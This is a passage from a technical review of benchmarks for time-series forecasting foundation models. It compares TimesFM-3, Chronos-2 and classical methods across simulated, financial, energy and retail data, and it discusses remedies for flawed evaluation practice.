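For each of the resulting 36 combinations of process and length, Ebrahim and colleagues divided every method's average MASE by the lowest average MASE for that combination. A ratio of 1 means the method was the best.

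| Method | Combinations won | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the shortest seasonal series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM-3 | 16 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 10 | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of three classical methods | 2 | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 2 | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Theta | 2 | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 4 | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

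TimesFM-3 and ARIMA perform similarly in a typical case, and TimesFM-3's advantage is that it never fails badly. The largest ARIMA failure came from seasonal series with only 24 monthly values, or two yearly cycles. With so little data, automatic ARIMA and automatic exponential smoothing mostly picked formulas without a seasonal part. Even on data generated by an exponential smoothing formula, exponential smoothing had an average MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. An analyst who knew the data were monthly could have avoided this by repeating last year's values.

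With at least four cycles, ARIMA's error on the seasonal ARIMA series was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. These series suit ARIMA perfectly, and it was also given the cycle length, which TimesFM-3 had to infer.

The four other foundation models that Ebrahim and colleagues ran on the same series were less steady than TimesFM-3, with worst ratios of 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. TimesFM-3 was also less steady on long forecasts. At a horizon of 48 steps, it forecast a fall to 128 on series that had levelled off near 200. Its MASE over those steps was 8.37, compared with 1.11 for repeating the last value.

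On the intermittent series, a gain in MASE can be worthless. TimesFM-3's MASE was 22% to 27% lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method. But about 70% of the values in these series are zero, and absolute error is lowest for forecasts near the median, which is zero or close to it. A forecast of zero at every step had a lower MASE than TimesFM-3 at all four lengths, though a shop that ordered stock by either forecast would keep running out.

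Simulated series aren't a random sample of what people forecast. Ebrahim and colleagues checked whether results on similar simulated series could predict TimesFM-3's advantage over ARIMA on each M4 series, and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.06). TimesFM-3's developers also trained it partly on synthetic series, so its training data may have included some of the same types of process, though not the simulated series themselves.

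In a further test on real data, every method forecast 101 monthly economic series for the 18 months from January 2025, after the end of TimesFM-3's documented training data. ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, followed by TiRex and the classical average at 0.556. TimesFM-3 had 0.607, partly because it extended the 2024 interest-rate cuts much too far. It did not differ significantly from the classical methods, except for the seasonal naive forecast, which it beat.

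### Simple patterns that foundation models miss

Average scores on real data can also hide failures on patterns that a simple formula gets right. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimpleTimeBench to look for these failures, using 28 simple processes such as straight lines, sine waves and random noise. The paper tests Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, giving each model 208 past steps to forecast the next 48.

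Chronos-2 did well on many of the series. On straight lines, its error was 1% of the error from forecasting the historical average. On exponential growth, however, its error was 37% of the error from repeating the last value, and its forecast changed only about half as much from step to step as the real series. Taking logarithms would turn the curve into a straight line, which linear regression could forecast almost exactly. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026) recounts that the first Chronos's developers had already noticed that it struggled with exponential trends.

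Ghoroghchian and colleagues cut Chronos-2's percentage error on exponential series by more than half by fine-tuning it on such series. Fine-tuning on all 28 processes together improved percentage error by a median of only about 5%. They suspect that the architecture limits how many such patterns the model can learn at once, but say that longer fine-tuning might have helped.

The other failure concerns leading indicators, which are extra series that move before the target does. Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave the models a copy of the target that ran 48 steps ahead, so the input already contained the values to be forecast. On random walks, this lowered Chronos-2's error from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of repeating the last value. Copying the indicator would have brought it to zero. The 48-step lead is a hard test for Chronos-2, because Ansari and colleagues say it captures such delays best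 within about 30 steps.

The result of a test on real data fell within that range. Two gauges on the Delaware River are 100 miles apart, and changes in the water reach the downstream gauge about 14 hours after the upstream one. Ghoroghchian and colleagues forecast 14 hours ahead with Chronos-2 and with an 840-parameter DLinear model that they trained for a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

| Model | MASE without the indicator | MASE with it | Improvement |
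| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronos-2, river | 7.16 | 6.74 | 6% |
| DLinear, river | 8.82 | 6.69 | 24% |
| Chronos-2, Nvidia share price | 10.56 | 9.90 | 6% |
| DLinear, Nvidia share price | 11.29 | 4.29 | 62% |

The share-price test used the future price itself as the indicator. No investor has that, so the test measures only whether a model can use a signal it is given. The river test is a realistic case. Chronos-2 was 19% more accurate than DLinear without the upstream gauge, and the two were equally accurate with it.

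## Does the overall winner also win in a particular domain?

Chronos-2 leads on both fev-bench and TIME, but a hospital or an electricity supplier forecasts only one kind of data. Syed, Ahamed and Wasi (2026) argue in *Time-Series Foundation Models Require Explicit Domain-Level Benchmarks*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, that such users can't rely on an overall ranking because each domain produces its data differently. Clinical records have irregular measurements, and the gaps can carry information. Financial series are very noisy, while weather and energy series follow physical laws and strong cycles.

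Syed and colleagues tested seven pretrained models on 72 datasets from six domains (healthcare, finance, energy, nature, transport and retail) and ranked them by MAE within each domain. No model dominated all six, and they report substantial variation between domains.

The lack of a universal winner is, on its own, weak evidence that the best model depends on the domain. Suppose one model really were the best in all six domains but, with only about 12 datasets in each, had a 70% chance of ranking first in any one of them. It would rank first in all six only 12% of the time. A stronger test would split the same 72 datasets into six random groups and check whether the rankings differ less between those groups than between the real domains.

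Syed and colleagues list two opposing views, one of which is that existing benchmarks are already detailed enough. GIFT-Eval gives this view some support, because Aksu and colleagues broke down their 2024 results by domain. Pretrained models led in most domains, but PatchTST and TFT, which were trained on each dataset, did very well in transport and in web and cloud operations. Someone forecasting web traffic could learn that from the existing table. But some domains, such as retail in GIFT-Eval and nature in fev-bench, contain very little data.

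The other opposing view is that models become universal through adaptation rather than evaluation. If so, a model's poor result before fine-tuning matters less, since users can fine-tune it on their own data. Tests in finance and electricity only slightly support this view.

### Index futures

Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, tested pretrained models on futures contracts for two American stock indices, the Nasdaq-100 and the S&P 500. Over a few minutes, these futures prices move almost at random, so the baseline to beat is a forecast of no change in price.

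Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.5, Moirai-2.0 and TiRex each received 400 past steps and forecast 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead. Upadhyay prepared the input in four ways: as prices, as one-minute returns (roughly, percentage changes), as returns divided by recent volatility, and on a "volume clock", where each step covers a fixed number of traded contracts instead of a minute. With two markets, this made 160 combinations. A combination counted as a win only if the model's MAE was at least 0.5% below the baseline's, with a 95% confidence interval entirely below it.

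| Input | Model's MAE divided by the no-change forecast's |
| --- | --- |
| Prices | 1.019 to 1.145 |
| Returns, plain or divided by volatility | 1.007 to 2.07 |
| Volume clock | 1.07 to 139 |

None of the 160 combinations beat the baseline. Upadhyay found the same for all 120 combinations without the volume clock on data from September and October 2026, after every model had been released. Upadhyay calls the study preregistered, though the plan was a time-stamped local file and not an entry in a public registry.

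Chronos-2, the leader of fev-bench, had the lowest ratio in the table, 1.007, but it still lost to a forecast that requires no computation. A finance leaderboard containing only pretrained models would have ranked Chronos-2 near the top without showing that loss.

Specialised training did not help either. Kronos is a model pretrained on more than 12 billion financial records. On Nasdaq validation data, its small version had an MAE 72% above the baseline's, compared with 2% to 8% above for the Chronos models, TimesFM and Moirai. Fine-tuning it on Nasdaq data raised the gap to 99%.

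Upadhyay also made placebo data by giving real one-minute price moves random directions, so that no model could predict the direction. On this data, the models forecast moves 0.92 to 1.14 times as large as on the real data, and their errors were the same.

Volatility, the size of price moves, is easier to forecast than their direction. A standard baseline is HAR (the heterogeneous autoregressive model), a regression on past volatility averaged over several time spans. At the 5-minute horizon, Moirai-2.0's error was 2.9% lower than HAR's on the Nasdaq contract and 1.9% lower on the S&P contract. Error here is QLIKE, a measure used for volatility forecasts.

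The gain came from the preprocessing. Upadhyay had divided Moirai's input by an exponentially weighted moving average of past squared returns, which is itself a simple volatility forecast. That average alone beat HAR by 4.5% and 3.2%, so it was a better forecast than Moirai's. At 30 minutes and longer, no model beat HAR.

### A finance score that rewards a useless rule

Finance papers often report a rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which can be high even without skill. Upadhyay computed one for each day's forecasts and averaged it over days. At the 30-minute horizon, Kronos scored +0.188, but a simple rule that the price will return to its average over the last 400 minutes scored +0.348. The rule still scored +0.331 on data with random directions, where no rule can have skill.

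This happens because a correlation within one day compares each price with the whole day's average, which includes later prices. If a price is high compared with the rest of the day, many later prices must be lower, so the rule "high prices will fall" looks right in hindsight, even on a random walk.

Upadhyay derived the size of the effect for a simple case, in which the forecast is minus the current price and the target is the next step's change. With n forecasts a day and a variance of σ² for each step, the expected covariance within a day is

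σ² × (n − 1) / (2n)

With 12 forecasts a day, the measured covariance is 0.46σ², although the true covariance is zero. A finance leaderboard based on this score could rank a model first for predicting that prices return to their average.

Upadhyay also tested the models on artificial data in which each one-minute move repeated the previous move's direction 80% of the time. At 5 minutes, nearly all the models had a lower MAE than the no-change forecast, by 2% to 5%, compared with 7% to 9% for a forecaster who knew the rule. The models can therefore pick up a strong short-term signal. When moves repeated less than about 60% of the time, even the informed forecaster rarely passed the detection test, so the study can't rule out small patterns in real prices. Still, other finance studies that Upadhyay cites had similar results. On 19 bond and currency instruments, for example, four pretrained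 models did no better than a random walk.

### One home's electricity use

Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, used the daily electricity consumption of a single home in 2023 and 2024. No model had trained on this private record. They ran three pretrained models without further training, and measured the MAE for several combinations of history and horizon:

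| Past days given | Days to forecast | TimeGPT | TiRex | TimesFM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 7 | 6.60 | 6.94 | 5.07 |
| 30 | 7 | 6.52 | 5.71 | 5.83 |
| 60 | 30 | 5.60 | 4.61 | 4.08 |
| 128 | 128 | 6.91 | 3.78 | 4.63 |
| 365 | 365 | 6.44 | 5.90 | 5.30 |

TimesFM is best in three rows and TiRex in two. The last row uses 730 of the 731 days on record, so at most two test windows are possible, one day apart.

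Karaouli and colleagues then fine-tuned TimesFM on the home's data for the 128-day task, which lowered its MAE from 4.63 to 4.49. They also trained SAMFormer, a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters, from scratch, and it reached 4.28. They conclude that a small dedicated model can beat a foundation model with 500 million parameters.

Their own results weaken this conclusion. With no training on the home's data, TiRex had an MAE of 3.78 on the 128-day task, 12% lower than SAMFormer's. Unless the two experiments used different test days, a pretrained model was the best of the group. The comparison also has no seasonal naive forecast or method from electricity forecasting, so it can't show whether any of the models was good by the field's standards.

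Data from one home also doesn't represent the whole energy domain well. Pan and Ezzat (2026) point out in *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* that electricity prices depend strongly on contextual information and shift over time. A model that forecasts consumption well may therefore not forecast prices well. Training data matters too, since Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that pretrained models gained most on data similar to what they were trained on.

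### Totals and individual customers

Even within one company, the best method can depend on which series the forecaster needs. Islam and Mohammed work for Field Nation, a marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site jobs. The company's own forecasting rule takes the value from the same month last year and adjusts it for recent growth. It ranked second of 19 methods on the market total but 23rd of 25 on individual customers, where 19 of the other 24 methods were significantly better.

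The two evaluations differed in more than the choice of series, so Islam and Mohammed reran them with the same 19 methods and eight cut-off dates. The rule was still second on the total but 17th on individual customers. The total also gives large customers more weight, but this explains little of the reversal. When they weighted each customer by monthly volume, the rule rose only from 23rd to 20th of 25.

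Most of the reversal comes from adding up the series. In a typical month, the market total moves by 7% of its average level, compared with 32% for the median customer's spending. Customers' ups and downs partly cancel in the total, but a shared seasonal pattern remains.

A simplified example shows why this changes the winner. Suppose every customer's spending has a seasonal swing of 6% (as a standard deviation) and random variation of 32% that is independent of other customers. In the total of 256 equally large customers, the seasonal swing is still 6%. The random variation shrinks by the square root of 256, which is 16, and becomes 2%. These are the typical errors (root mean squared) of two simple forecasts:

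| Forecast | One customer | Total of 256 customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same month last year | 45% | 2.8% |
| Average of the last 12 months | 34% | 6.4% |

Repeating the value from the same month last year captures the seasonal pattern but also copies that month's random variation. Averaging the past 12 months removes most of the random variation but misses the seasonal pattern. The average is more accurate for a single customer, where random variation is the larger problem. Repeating last year's value is much more accurate for the total across customers, which has little random variation.

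Islam and Mohammed also split the market into smaller and smaller groups. They sorted customers into groups by size, and then repeated the test with random groups. The table gives the rule's rank among the 19 methods, by percentage error:

| Groups | Customers per group | Rank, grouped by size | Rank, grouped at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 6 |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 10 |
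| 125 | 46 | 16 | 15 |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 16 |

The rule falls more slowly with random groups, because each group contains some large customers and is smoother. With either kind of grouping, its good result on the total disappears well before the groups shrink to single customers.

Because the marketplace data are private, Islam and Mohammed repeated the test on M5, a public dataset of Walmart sales covering 30,490 combinations of product and store. A rule of the same kind ranked first of seven methods on total sales but last on individual products, where all six other methods were significantly better. After they added five pretrained models, the rule ranked second of 12 on total sales and still last on individual products. FlowState, a pretrained model, was best on total sales, while a version of exponential smoothing was best on individual products.

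The reversal was weaker for Australian tourism, where the 304 individual series are already smooth. The rule ranked first on the national total and last on the individual series, but only one of the six other methods was significantly better on those series.

fev-bench's MASE gives each series its own score before averaging. A retailer that wants forecasts for every product can use such a ranking more safely than one that needs only the national total.

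### How much choosing by customer gains

The per-customer results also show whether the leaders of public benchmarks do well on one company's data. DeepAR and NHITS, two neural networks trained on the company's customers, had the lowest root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE, a version of MASE based on squared errors). TimesFM-2.5 was third and Chronos-2 eighth. TimesFM-2.5 had the lowest MASE, at 0.926 against 0.932 for DeepAR. Chronos-2 beats TimesFM-2.5 on fev-bench but trailed it here on both metrics, though never by much, with a MASE of 0.947.

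Islam and Mohammed also divided the customers by how regularly they buy and how much the amounts they buy vary. NHITS was best on smooth demand, DeepAR on two kinds of irregular demand, and IMAPA, a method designed for series with many zeros, on intermittent demand. They take this as a reason to choose a method by customer type.

A second experiment suggests that choosing methods separately for each customer gains little. Field Nation's procedure scores every method on a customer's earlier months and averages the forecasts of the best three. Islam and Mohammed measured the gap between always using the company's old rule and picking the best method for each customer in hindsight. The procedure closed 55% of that gap. Using DeepAR for every customer with enough history, and the old rule for the rest, closed 52%. However, Islam and Mohammed had identified DeepAR as the overall winner on the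 company's own data, not on a public leaderboard.

### Results by structural feature

Researchers can also group series by structure, regardless of domain. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang et al., 2026) defines eight structural features. Five describe a single series: a trend, several overlapping cycles, cycles that change in strength, jumps between levels, and occasional events separated by quiet periods. The other three are a movement shared by several series, one series following another, and a response to covariates.

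They took real windows from GIFT-Eval and fev-bench-mini that clearly had one of the features, and made copies in which it was stronger. For a trend, they fitted a straight line to the history and changed each value like this:

new value = old value + (λ − 1) × slope × (steps after the last known value)

Steps before the last known value count as negative. The factor λ is a random number between 1.25 and 3. For example, λ = 2 doubles the slope. The last known value stays the same, which avoids a sudden jump where the forecast begins.

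TimesFM-3 had the lowest MASE on most features in all four test suites. The last column lists the exceptions, with the best model and how much higher TimesFM-3's error was:

| Test suite | Features with TimesFM-3 first | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GIFT-Eval, short horizons | 5 of 8 | Level jumps (Toto-2.0, 3.7%), events (Chronos-2, 3.0%), covariates (Toto-2.0, 0.8%) |
| GIFT-Eval, medium horizons | 7 of 8 | Level jumps (Chronos-2, 1.5%) |
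| GIFT-Eval, long horizons | 5 of 8 | Trend (Chronos-2, 1.1%), level jumps (Timer-3.5, 2.3%), events (Timer-3.5, 0.5%) |
| fev-bench-mini | 7 of 8 | Events (Chronos-2, 12%) |

In 31 of the 32 cases, TimesFM-3 was within 4% of the best model. A user who picked it for everything would have lost little accuracy, except on the occasional events in fev-bench-mini. The 32 cases overlap, though, because the three GIFT-Eval suites share many datasets and one window can have several features.

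Zhang and colleagues then checked whether results by feature help choose a model for real, unmodified data. They set aside one group of related datasets at a time and used the rest to recommend three models. A recommendation succeeded if it included the best model on the set-aside data.

| Basis for the recommendation | Successes out of 211 |
| --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | 138 (65.4%) |
| Accuracy on the relevant feature | 140 (66.4%) |
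| Response to a change in the relevant feature | 145 (68.7%) |

Picking three of the seven pretrained models at random would include the best one 43% of the time, so the overall ranking is clearly informative. Knowing the structure of the series added at most seven successes. Zhang and colleagues call the improvements modest and conclude that one feature or one measure isn't enough to choose a model reliably.

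The "response" in the last row measures how far the change in a model's forecast is from the correct change when the feature becomes stronger. A perfect response scores 0, and ignoring the change scores 1. On trends, TimesFM-3 scored between 1.08 and 1.37, which is worse than ignoring the steeper trend. A straight-line forecast scored almost 0. But on GIFT-Eval's short horizons, the straight line did worse on the trend series, with a MASE of 8.07 compared with 2.05 for TimesFM-3. Real series rarely follow their trend exactly, and a straight line captures only the trend.

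### Frequency and horizon

In *Forecasting with Deep Learning*, Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2024) looked for similar exceptions to NHITS's overall win. They compared its SMAPE with that of six classical methods on 99,140 monthly, quarterly and yearly series from the M3 and M4 competitions and a tourism dataset.

NHITS had the lowest average error at all three frequencies, though its lead was smaller on yearly data. It was about level with Theta and exponential smoothing at the first forecast step and ahead of every classical method at the last. On individual series, however, it beat Theta only about half the time, so its average error was lower because its wins were, on average, larger than its losses.

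In *ModelRadar*, a follow-up with 24 methods and 75,797 monthly and quarterly series, Cerqueira et al. (2025) tuned each neural network with 20 random settings. NHITS again came first overall, and the breakdown shows where it did not:

| Condition | Method with the lowest error |
| --- | --- |
| All series | NHITS |
| Monthly series | NHITS |
| Quarterly series | NHITS |
| First step of the forecast | Exponential smoothing |
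| Last step of the forecast | NHITS |
| Seasonal series | NHITS |
| Series without a seasonal pattern | NHITS |
| Series with a stable level | Theta |
| Series without a stable level | NHITS |
| Hardest 10% of series | Simple exponential smoothing |

Places below the winner changed more. TFT was second on monthly series but eighth of ten on quarterly ones.

A forecaster can't act on some of these exceptions. Cerqueira et al. defined the hardest series as those where the seasonal naive forecast had the largest errors in the test period, and nobody knows those errors in advance. That definition also selects series that didn't repeat their last cycle, so it probably favours simple exponential smoothing, which has no seasonal part. The same problem affects their finding that several classical methods beat NHITS on anomalies, because they counted a value as an anomaly if it fell far outside the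 range that the seasonal naive method predicted.

The horizon, by contrast, is known before the forecast. A business that forecasts only one month ahead would have done better with exponential smoothing than with the overall winner.

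## Which remedies have been proposed, and what does each fix?

Researchers have proposed remedies for most of these faults, but every remedy has a drawback, and some conflict. For example, using identical settings makes models easier to compare, but tuning each model separately better shows what it can do.

### Fixed protocols and shared code

Under a fixed protocol, a benchmark's organisers choose the data splits, horizons, test windows and error measures, and publish code that applies them to every model. TFB, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench work this way. If everyone uses the code, no model gains an advantage from using a different split or dropping the last batch.

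The official GIFT-Eval leaderboard also lets teams reuse each other's scores safely. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) compares a new pretrained model with rivals' scores from the leaderboard and reports the same three numbers for each model (the geometric means of MASE and CRPS, and the average rank). On the long-horizon suite, reusing scores has often mixed results from different test code.

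TFB and GIFT-Eval bundle models, data and test code. Shchur and colleagues argue that such bundles are hard to extend and that the models in them go out of date. Their fev library therefore contains no models. It defines tasks, splits the data, scores forecasts and averages the results. It also stores the full task definition with every score, so a reader can check that two scores refer to the same task.

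MASE depends on the cycle length, so small software differences can change the score. Shchur and colleagues warn that a new version of pandas, a common Python data library, can change the cycle length that test code infers. In the earlier shop example, the seasonal naive forecast missed by an average of 3 units on past data, and the model's MASE was 0.5. If the code took the cycle to be one quarter instead of four, the denominator would rise from 3 units to 13.7, the average change between neighbouring quarters, and the MASE of the same forecast would fall to 0.11.

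Shared code can also spread mistakes. Discarding the last batch became common because so many projects reused Informer's code. A fixed setting can put some models at a disadvantage. DLinear's developers had warned that it underfits with look-back windows shorter than 336 steps, yet many papers gave every model 96 steps for fairness. Brigato and colleagues point out that this setting was already known to hurt a baseline.

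fev-bench also has a fixed rule for leakage. If developers report that a model trained on a task's data, Shchur and colleagues replace its score on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model with no reported leakage. Dropping the task for one model would leave the models with different sets of tasks, and dropping it for all of them would shrink the benchmark with each new entry.

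The rule hurts models that are better than Chronos-Bolt and helps weaker ones. Moirai-2.0 has Chronos-Bolt's scores substituted on 28% of tasks, so its win rate of 67.4% partly measures Chronos-Bolt, whose own win rate is 67.0%. The rule has little effect on the top of the table. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks on which any other model had reported leakage, the order of the remaining models stayed the same.

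Aksu and colleagues published about 230 billion data points for pretraining that do not overlap with GIFT-Eval, which helps developers avoid leakage. Live tests exclude leakage altogether, but they can take months to produce a score.

### Equal tuning budgets

Fixed settings can put models at a disadvantage, so an evaluator can tune every model with the same number of trials over a published range. Brigato and colleagues recommend this for all baselines and used 40 trials for each. *A Unified Hyperparameter Optimization Pipeline for Transformer-Based Time Series Forecasting Models* (2025) provides shared tuning code, built on TSLib, that keeps the settings with the lowest validation error. *TempusBench*, from a NeurIPS workshop, extends a single tuning procedure to other types of model, such as XGBoost.

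*TSPP* (2023) rebuilt several popular networks in a shared framework and improved on them, so published networks may have a lot of room for improvement.

The main drawback of tuning every neural network is the computing time. On fev-bench's median task, TFT takes about 14 minutes per 100 series, including training. If each trial took as long, a 40-trial search would take more than nine hours per 100 series. Stopping poor trials early shortens the search, but running it for every neural network on 100 tasks would still take a lot of computation. Shchur and colleagues searched over preprocessing settings for the decision-tree models but describe no such search for the neural networks.

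Publishing the search ranges lets readers check whether a model's best setting was at the edge of its range, as it was for two of the models compared with CometNet. A tuning budget doesn't determine how wide each range should be, and it has no clear meaning for a pretrained model, whose developers chose most of its settings during pretraining. Even careful tuning can give inconsistent results, as the two careful searches on ETTh1 did for DLinear and iTransformer.

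### Compulsory simple baselines

A compulsory baseline sets a minimum score that any new model should beat, but that minimum can be very low. On fev-bench, 18 of the 21 models have a better MASE skill score than the seasonal naive forecast, but only 14 beat the statistical ensemble and only 10 beat LightGBM, a decision-tree method that takes about 3 seconds per 100 series on the median task.

The three neural networks trained on each task (TFT, PatchTST and DeepAR) all score below LightGBM on this measure. In a paper that left out LightGBM, TFT's 20.5% reduction in error against the seasonal naive forecast would look like a success. The baselines also need to suit the error measure. On the scaled quantile loss, TFT is well ahead of LightGBM (32.2% against 21.0%).

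Baselines need sensible settings too. To save time, Shchur and colleagues gave the statistical methods only the last 1,000 steps of each series and limited their cycle length to 200 steps. A day contains 288 five-minute readings or 1,440 one-minute readings, so these methods can't model a daily cycle on the 13 tasks with such data. Part of the pretrained models' lead on those tasks may come from this limit.

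Papers can also omit neural baselines. Brigato and colleagues note that papers introducing recent winning models tended to leave out N-BEATS, although it had done well in TSLib's comparison.

Adding a few classical methods and a decision-tree model to a leaderboard takes little compute. It shows readers which models perform worse than these baselines, but it doesn't help them rank the models that perform better.

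### The model card, and changing one thing at a time

Moretti and colleagues showed that hidden differences in inputs and parameters could reverse the order of leading models. They propose a short form, the forecasting model card, on which developers record those choices:

| Part of the card | What developers record |
| --- | --- |
| Model setting | Look-back window, whether the model can forecast a series it has not trained on, and how it handles missing readings |
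| Configuration | Whether all series share the same parameters, and which parameters they do not share |
| Preprocessing and inputs | Scaling, calendar features and other extra inputs |
| Processing over time | The modules used, and how computing needs grow with the length of the series |
| Processing across series | The modules used, and how computing needs grow with the number of series |

With such a card, readers would have seen iTransformer's calendar inputs and TimeMixer's series-specific parameters without searching the code. Filling it in takes little effort. But the card has no fields for the number of tuning trials, the search range, the test code or the pretraining data, so it needs to be combined with other remedies. It also discloses differences without measuring their effects, so a reader who learns that iTransformer had calendar inputs still doesn't know how much they helped.

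Moretti and colleagues want researchers to measure a new component's effect by testing it with everything else held fixed. *Beyond Holistic Models* (2026), which benchmarks individual components, similarly criticizes earlier comparisons, including TFB, for mostly treating each model as a single unit.

Three ways of sharing parameters, two sets of inputs, five modules for time and two for relations across series make 60 versions. With 40 trials each, a full comparison would require training 2,400 networks per dataset. Researchers can test far fewer if they change one part at a time, but then they may miss combinations that work well.

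Moretti and colleagues agree that better datasets and fair tuning come first in fixing benchmarking, but they don't think these are enough. Neither would have shown readers that TimeMixer's lead over iTransformer on Electricity came from its series-specific parameters.

### Scores by domain

Reporting scores by domain shows specialists how models perform on their own kind of data and takes almost no extra work, but each score is then based on far fewer tasks. On fev-bench, a surprising result on one task changes a model's win rate against another model by 1 percentage point overall, but by 20 points within the nature domain, which has only five tasks.

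To see how much this matters, suppose one model beats another on 60% of tasks of every kind. The table gives the chance that the better model comes out ahead within each fev-bench domain, counting a tie as half a win. The last column assumes that the same model wins every task from a given source, so each source counts once. The source counts are approximate because some sources are closely related.

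| Domain | Datasets | Tasks | Sources | Chance, if tasks are independent | Chance, if each source counts once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 26 | 26 | 10 | 85% | 73% |
| Cloud computing | 20 | 20 | 3 | 81% | 65% |
| Retail | 20 | 20 | 8 | 81% | 71% |
| Economics | 10 | 12 | 8 | 75% | 71% |
| Healthcare | 8 | 10 | 4 | 73% | 65% |
| Transport | 7 | 7 | 3 | 71% | 65% |
| Nature | 5 | 5 | 2 | 68% | 60% |
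| All | 96 | 100 | 38 | 98% | 89% |

In the nature category, the worse of two models would lead about a third of the time even if the five tasks were independent. They come from only two sources, so the true figure is probably closer to 40%. Cloud computing has 20 tasks, but 15 of them come from one collection, so its ranking is less reliable than it would be with 20 independent tasks. With 21 models instead of two, the best one is even less likely to finish first.

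Significance tests can't make up for the missing data. Even if a model beat a rival on all five nature tasks, the sign test's p-value would be 0.06.

A domain table is still useful for spotting large gaps between models. When the gaps are small, the overall ranking is often the better guide, even for a specialist. In Zhang and colleagues' test, choosing models by overall ranking worked almost as well as choosing them by their results on the relevant type of series.

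A larger benchmark for a single domain gives detail about that domain with less noise. Shchur and colleagues hope that others will use fev to build such benchmarks. Cloud monitoring already has one, BOOM, which is the source of fev-bench's 15 cloud monitoring tasks. But someone has to collect enough independent data for each domain, and more series from the same few sources would help little.

### Adjusting for how predictable the data are

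An average error also mixes a model's skill with the difficulty of the data. Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Ranking*, propose scoring the difficulty of every test window separately. Their method compares the history that a model receives with the future it has to forecast:

1. Subtract the mean from the history and from the future.
2. Break both into waves of different frequencies.
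3. For each frequency, measure the coherence, a number from 0 to 1 for how consistently the wave in the history is related to the wave in the future.
4. Multiply the strength of each future wave by (1 − coherence). This is the part that the history doesn't explain.
5. Add up the unexplained parts, and add the squared difference between the two means. The result is a reference error.
6. Calculate predictability as 1 − reference error / variance of the future, with a minimum of 0.

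For example, suppose the future has a variance of 1, with 0.8 from the daily cycle and 0.2 from everything else. If the coherence is 0.9 for the cycle and 0.25 for the rest, the unexplained parts are 0.08 and 0.15. If the mean also shifts by 0.3, that adds 0.09. The reference error is the sum of these three parts, 0.32, and the predictability is 0.68.

By this measure, predictability is 0.75 to 0.83 on Electricity, depending on the horizon, and only 0.27 to 0.31 on ETTh2. This supports the suspicion that PatchTST's low MSE on Electricity is largely due to easy data. Feng and colleagues found that the reference error usually correlated at about 0.8 or more with the errors of five tested models. Exceptions included DLinear on ETTh2 at 720 steps, where the correlation was 0.44.

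Predictability scores can reveal differences that an average hides. On ETTh1 at the 96-hour horizon, the five models had nearly equal MSEs, between 0.381 and 0.391. Feng and colleagues grouped the windows by predictability. On one channel, the convolutional network TimesNet had lower errors on the hard windows, and DLinear was competitive or better on the easy ones. On another channel, DLinear fell behind on the hardest windows.

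The method is fast, but the reference error isn't a true limit on accuracy. Feng and colleagues call it a lower bound for a certain class of linear methods, but trained models can do better because they learn from many other windows. In 9 of the 24 dataset-horizon combinations in their main table, the average MSE of the five models was below this bound. On Electricity at 96 steps, for instance, the models averaged 0.166 and the bound was 0.239.

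Calculating a predictability score requires the actual future values, so a forecaster can't use it to decide in advance which model to run. Because all the models in a benchmark forecast the same windows, knowing that a window was hard doesn't change which model did best on it. Predictability scores are more useful for comparing results across datasets and for finding where a model loses accuracy.

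### Stress tests built on scenarios

Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, argue that benchmarks should simulate conditions like those of Winter Storm Uri, which brought record heating demand, frozen power plants and sensor failures to Texas in February 2021. Load-forecasting models with low errors on ordinary test data were not prepared for that combination. Existing robustness tests mostly add random noise or delete random values, which does not resemble what happens in a storm.

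They sort failures into four types:

| | One series | Several related series |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary event | A shock with a start, a peak and an end | Each series looks normal, but the usual relations between them break |
| Lasting change | A new pattern, possibly with missing readings | A fault spreads from one series to others |

A designer takes a real series and applies a rule with adjustable settings, such as the size and length of a demand surge. For example, the designer could add a surge that peaks at 20% above normal and fades over six hours, then repeat it at 40% and 60%. The evaluator reports the settings and the error at each level. A grid operator could then see that one model copes with a 20% surge but fails at 40%, which an average over ordinary days can't show.

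Zhao and colleagues answer three objections to testing models on invented crises. They argue that larger training sets may not solve the problem, because a model that has seen every past crisis may still fail in a new kind of crisis. They use invented crises because there are too few real ones to test each type at several levels of severity. Because developers could train for the published scenarios, they suggest keeping some combinations of settings secret until the test.

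They also say that stress tests reduce leakage, since a model can't have seen a newly constructed failure. This is only partly true, because a model that memorised the original series could still recall the right answer if the designer corrupts the history to imitate a broken sensor but leaves the future unchanged.

For demand surges, the designer has to invent the future as well as the history, so the score depends on how realistically the surge fades. Checking this requires experts from each field, which is probably the biggest burden. Zhao and colleagues propose a framework but report no test results, and they list shared libraries of scenarios as an open problem. The closest existing test, by Zhang and colleagues, used real series with strengthened features and improved model choice only modestly.

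### Measures beyond the average error

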